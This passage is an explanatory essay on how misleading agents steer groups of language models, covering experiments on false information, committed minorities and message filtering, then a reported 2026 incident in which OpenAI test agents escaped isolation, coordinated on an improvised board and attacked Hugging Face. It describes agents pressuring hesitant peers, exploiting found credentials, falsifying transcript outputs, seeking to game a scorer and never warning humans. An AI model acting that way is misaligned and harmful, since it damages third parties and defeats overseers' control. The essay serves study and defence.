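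Wan and colleagues then gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group a false story and the opposite position from the others. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these stories as false when it could read the full article. In the discussion, however, each honest agent had only part of the article, and 58.9 percent of the groups' final conclusions contained the false information. When the false information entered the discussion early, only 12.6 percent of final conclusions left it out.

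The paper also reports that the groups kept 19.3 percent of the critical facts with the malicious agent and 46.5 percent without it. The drop may be smaller, because the test used news stories and 46.5 percent is the share GPT-4.1 kept in moral dilemmas in the main results. In news stories, it kept 32.2 percent.

Wan and colleagues propose a shared record of evidence as a remedy but didn't test it. If an ordinary program kept each fact as its source first stated it, later summaries couldn't drop it. The record would also preserve false statements, so it would need to show who supplied each statement and whether anyone else had seen the same thing.

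### Minorities that never give in

Several misleading agents can also work together, and some of them may influence a group just by never changing their position. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 agents built on the small model Llama 3.2 discuss four political topics for ten rounds. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most agents started near the middle and could move one step per round, while up to ten biased agents stayed at 2 and kept giving reasons. The table shows how far the other agents moved towards them on average:

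| Topic | No biased agents | 4 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Immigration limits | 0.78 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.92 |
| Mathematical model | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

On three of the topics, the agents drifted towards agreement even without biased agents. After subtracting that drift, the effect of ten biased agents is still large, at 1.1 to 1.5 points. Berjawi and colleagues didn't test a minority that pushed against the drift, and such a minority might have had less success. The comparison with the mathematical model isn't very informative, because they set that model so that each agent's starting opinion always kept half the weight, which limits how far any agent's opinion can move.

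Groups of language models can also become confident of a falsehood without any misleading agent, so a confident wrong consensus does not prove that anyone steered the group. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, and used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. The groups based on four of the models became confident of false claims, whatever the shape of the network.

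The size a minority needs is easier to measure when the group only has to settle on a convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a matching game like the one in Centola and colleagues' experiment on people, with two letters to choose from. Once the whole group used one letter, the researchers added committed agents that always chose the other, and looked for the smallest number that could convert the rest:

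| Model | Group size | To overturn the favored letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The favored letter is the one that groups of that model usually settled on when they started with no convention in place. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the other letter without outside pressure. The range is far too wide for a general rule such as a quarter of the group. A designer would have to test the particular model and convention.

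Tests should also account for which agents talk to each other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated the same kind of game with 10,000 agents, using choices recorded from four models. On a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed was 16 percent if they were scattered at random, 35 percent if they were the agents with the fewest contacts, and 3 percent if they were the best connected. A defender should therefore check the best-connected agents most carefully.

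A test in which every agent can talk to every other can also make a group look safer than it is. In such a test, overturning the convention that groups of Phi-4 favored took 29 percent of the agents being committed to an alternative, but it took only 13 percent when each agent had four contacts. Groups of Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern. Their threshold was 24 percent when every agent could talk to every other and 31 percent when each had four contacts. These thresholds, like the one for people, apply to conventions, not facts.

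### Filtering messages

Engineers had to deal with unreliable members of a group long before language models existed. In computing, a component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different false reports to different neighbors. A common defense is for each component to discard the most extreme reports before combining the rest. If five thermometers in a building read 20, 20, 21, 22 and 90 degrees because the fifth is broken, dropping the highest and lowest readings leaves an average of 21. But if the fifth thermometer works and is the only one near a fire, the same rule discards the evidence of the fire.

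Answers in words have no highest or lowest value, so a filter for language models needs another way to rank them. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposed giving more weight to confident agents, and reported good results even when 85.7 percent of the agents were faulty. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, pointed out that a misleading agent can simply claim to be certain. In their alternative, the receiving agent does the scoring:

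1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbors' answers and scores each of them in the same way.
3. Among the answers that scored below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain, and the process repeats.

F should be at least the number of unreliable neighbors any agent may have. The network also needs enough links to remain connected after every agent ignores F others.

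Lee and colleagues compared the two filters using misleading agents that always claimed full confidence. In the hardest test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three misleading agents on competition mathematics problems. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 10 percent of the problems with the confidence filter and 93.3 percent with the new filter. However, the four had solved every problem before the discussion began and outnumbered the three misleading agents, so a vote on first answers would have been right every time.

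The filter is more useful when some honest members need help. In a group of seven with one misleading agent, tested on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the filter let the two weaker honest agents improve from about 43 percent accuracy to between 55 and 60 percent, depending on the network. The four stronger ones improved slightly, from 68 to about 71 percent.

The misleading agents in these tests repeated answers from a weaker model and didn't adapt to what the others said. That is a fairly easy case, because the filter guarantees only that every answer an agent keeps scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A false argument that is good enough to earn a high score still passes the filter.

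The filter can also discard an honest dissenter's correct answer. Suppose four members of the software panel have misread the same line of code and the fifth has read it correctly. Each of the four is likely to score the fifth member's answer below its own and, with F set to 1, will discard it. The dissenter will keep at least three of the four wrong answers. The four then continue their discussion without the only correct answer, although nobody was trying to mislead them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an overconfident agent rejects its neighbors' correct answers and stays wrong. A panel could reduce the damage by having someone check the discarded answers instead of deleting them.

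### Training agents to hold their ground

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found that filters restored part of the accuracy that groups had lost to a misleading agent, while training the honest agents to keep their answers restored nearly all of it. However, the researchers did not retrain the misleading agent to get around either defense.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes one way to set up such training. Each training example contains a question and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The model response states the correct answer, names the rhetorical technique in the argument, explains that the technique isn't evidence, and repeats the correct answer.

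The argument in these examples is always wrong, so a model could also become less likely to accept good arguments, as happened with some of Hussain and Nielbo's prompts. Adding examples where the other speaker is right and the model should change its answer might prevent this. A fair test would measure how well the model both rejects bad arguments and accepts good ones.

Even for a well-trained agent, holding on to a first answer helps only if that answer is worth keeping. In Yan and colleagues' stories, most agents began with "unknown" and could learn the truth only by believing what others told them. For tasks like that, an agent has to learn which testimony to trust.

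## Dissent among the agents in the Hugging Face incident

Researchers planted the misleading agents in those tests, but in July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an improvised board. About 700 of those later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

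Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning each agent wrote before acting, so they can reveal doubts that the other agents never saw.

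### Why agents joined

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct final answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face.

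The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the final answer, so they could have passed with what they already had. Agents that read the same paper drew the same wrong conclusion, which nobody had planted, and passed it on to newcomers.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part, some only briefly. Participation had been about 20 percent until one agent showed that the others could get data out of Hugging Face's servers. The 90 percent figure may overstate how readily agents joined, because it excludes any that looked at the board, disapproved and left early.

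Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would be useful, but much of what they knew about its usefulness came from the board. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

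### Coordinators and silence

A few agents took charge without anyone appointing them. One inherited the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Other agents later coordinated the attack. The group developed shared commands, such as HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a step and GO to approve one.

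These commands gave agents a way to object, but they also let agents treat silence as consent. One agent announced a risky step, said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it, and waited only about 40 seconds. Another found credentials for a different company's service and concluded it was free to see what they gave access to, because no other agent had issued a HOLD and the board hadn't prohibited it.

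Some agents pressed hesitant ones to continue. In one case, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit" because the results would save hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that its gut was against it, but decided to go ahead. (The investigators aren't certain that it did.)

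OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this message an "authorization" and continued.

A misleading agent could have exploited this easily, because for most of the period any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

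### Doubts, refusals and a veto

The agents often recognized that OpenAI had not intended what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task. They do not report how many agents questioned whether to take part, so there is no reliable figure for how common doubt was.

One agent reportedly declined to take part at all. It noticed that another agent seemed to be using a Hugging Face account for something malicious, and decided to stay away. There is no report that it told the others. A second agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had illegitimately obtained.

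OpenAI writes that "some agents" withdrew, without saying how many. It quotes the private reasoning of two, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". It also quotes a message on the board that began "I_DECLINE" and described the attack as off-task, so at least one agent objected publicly, though the attack continued. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models kept some scruples, but its account is compatible with that of the investigators, who don't claim to have found every refusal.

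In the clearest case of an objection changing what an agent did, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an email account it had found on a compromised system. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access) and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed.

The objector doesn't seem to have opposed the attack itself. Its name on the board matches that of the agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials. So an agent deeply involved in the attack could still stop a particular step, at least when the agent proposing it had doubts and had asked for objections. This is much easier than persuading hundreds of agents to abandon a project they have already begun.

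### No warning to a human

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all their transcripts to find out whether any agent had tried to warn a person. The model flagged ten cases, some of them false positives. The investigators estimated that three to six agents had considered warning someone, but none of them did.

Some agents thought that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for a way to reach someone. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." A few agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One that had seen a private key in some logs asked the board for urgent containment, so its warning went to the group that was probably responsible for the leak.

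### Comparison with the experiments

The investigators didn't set out to study conformity, so comparisons with the experiments are a matter of interpretation. The term "steered consensus" fits only partly, because coordinators deliberately pushed other agents to take part but seem to have shared the mistaken belief about the scorer themselves.

Separation between the agents was the first defense to fail. OpenAI traces the first messages between agents to May, during training. In early July the company rebuilt the software that carried the messages, which erased the agents' message board, but agents made a new one within days. In most experiments on separate votes, agents had no way to communicate unless the researcher provided one. The agents in this incident were stuck on difficult tasks and looked for help. A panel that relies on separate votes may therefore need to keep checking that its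 members are separate.

The group also had very little diversity. About 95 percent of the agents ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Copies of a model tend to fall for the same arguments, but they can act differently in different situations, and some of the agents that refused may well have run on that model too. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, so adding a second model from the same company did not prevent it.

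The agents seldom voiced their private doubts, which resembles the withholding that Mansuri and colleagues measured. However, the agents in that study withheld a different answer to the question, while many of the doubting agents in this incident apparently agreed with the others that the attack might be useful and doubted only that it was allowed. They could join the attack without hiding any disagreement about its usefulness, so making it safer to speak up might not have changed their decision.

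Agents that left quietly may have missed a chance to influence the rest, because later readers of the message board couldn't tell they had been there. In Milgram's experiment, the two rebels refused in front of the subject, and their example led most subjects to disobey. Newcomers to the board could see hundreds of agents taking part, and even a public refusal was one message among tens of thousands.

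### How far the evidence goes

This was one incident, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the examples are paraphrases. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators had so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing, which might have made the attackers look more scrupulous than they were. The search may also have missed a refusal or an attempted warning. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that the agents had falsified, although those the investigators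 found were small, obvious tests.

No one can say whether a vocal dissenter would have changed the outcome, because there was no comparison group. The attack slowed on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Researchers could test the effect of dissent by giving new agents copies of the board with and without a prominent, well-argued refusal.

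The instructions an agent starts with may matter more than dissent from its peers. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Krishnan (2026) points out in *How to control an agent swarm* that we can't tell from safeguards like these whether the agents would still want to compromise it.

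### Reporting channels for agents

A dissenter has to win over other members of the group, but one agent may be enough to warn someone outside it. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents on the board had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the attack. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995^1200, or about 99.8 percent. Copies of one model don't decide independently, so the real chance would be lower, but even a weak tendency to report could be valuable in a large group.

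*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give their agents channels for reporting misconduct by people or other agents, and train the agents to use them. Under the draft instructions, an agent should consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that an employee would have, and whether investigating would alert the wrongdoer. In one example, an agent notices that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test. It checks the records, finds that better versions have replaced them, and does not file a report.

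*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an earlier proposal, similarly includes incident reporting that agents could use when dealing with other agents. Either channel would address the reasons the agents gave for staying silent, because they would know whom to tell and that reporting was part of their job. The email case gives some reason for optimism, since an agent with doubts asked for a ruling when it knew where to ask.

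*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that such reports are less necessary when the wrongdoer is an AI system, because people can inspect and correct it directly. But that works only if someone is checking the system. OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Where such monitors work, agents' reports may add little, though they could still help if a monitor failed or someone tampered with it.

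False reports are the main drawback of a reporting channel. If 0.5 percent of agents reported something harmless, a test with 10,000 agents would produce 50 false alarms, and reviewers might start to ignore reports. A misleading agent could also fabricate evidence against an honest dissenter to get it removed from the group, so reviewers would need to ask for evidence they can check. The agents would also have to be unable to tamper with the channel, because they had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

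Someone also has to act on the reports. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since adopted rules under which staff should pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Its plan relies on automated monitoring and employees to raise those alerts. It is also training agents to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

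Companies have also proposed reporting incidents to one another. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an exchange called SAFE would analyze companies' reports for recurring failures, and its draft rules would require a report even if the agents had believed their environment was simulated. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.
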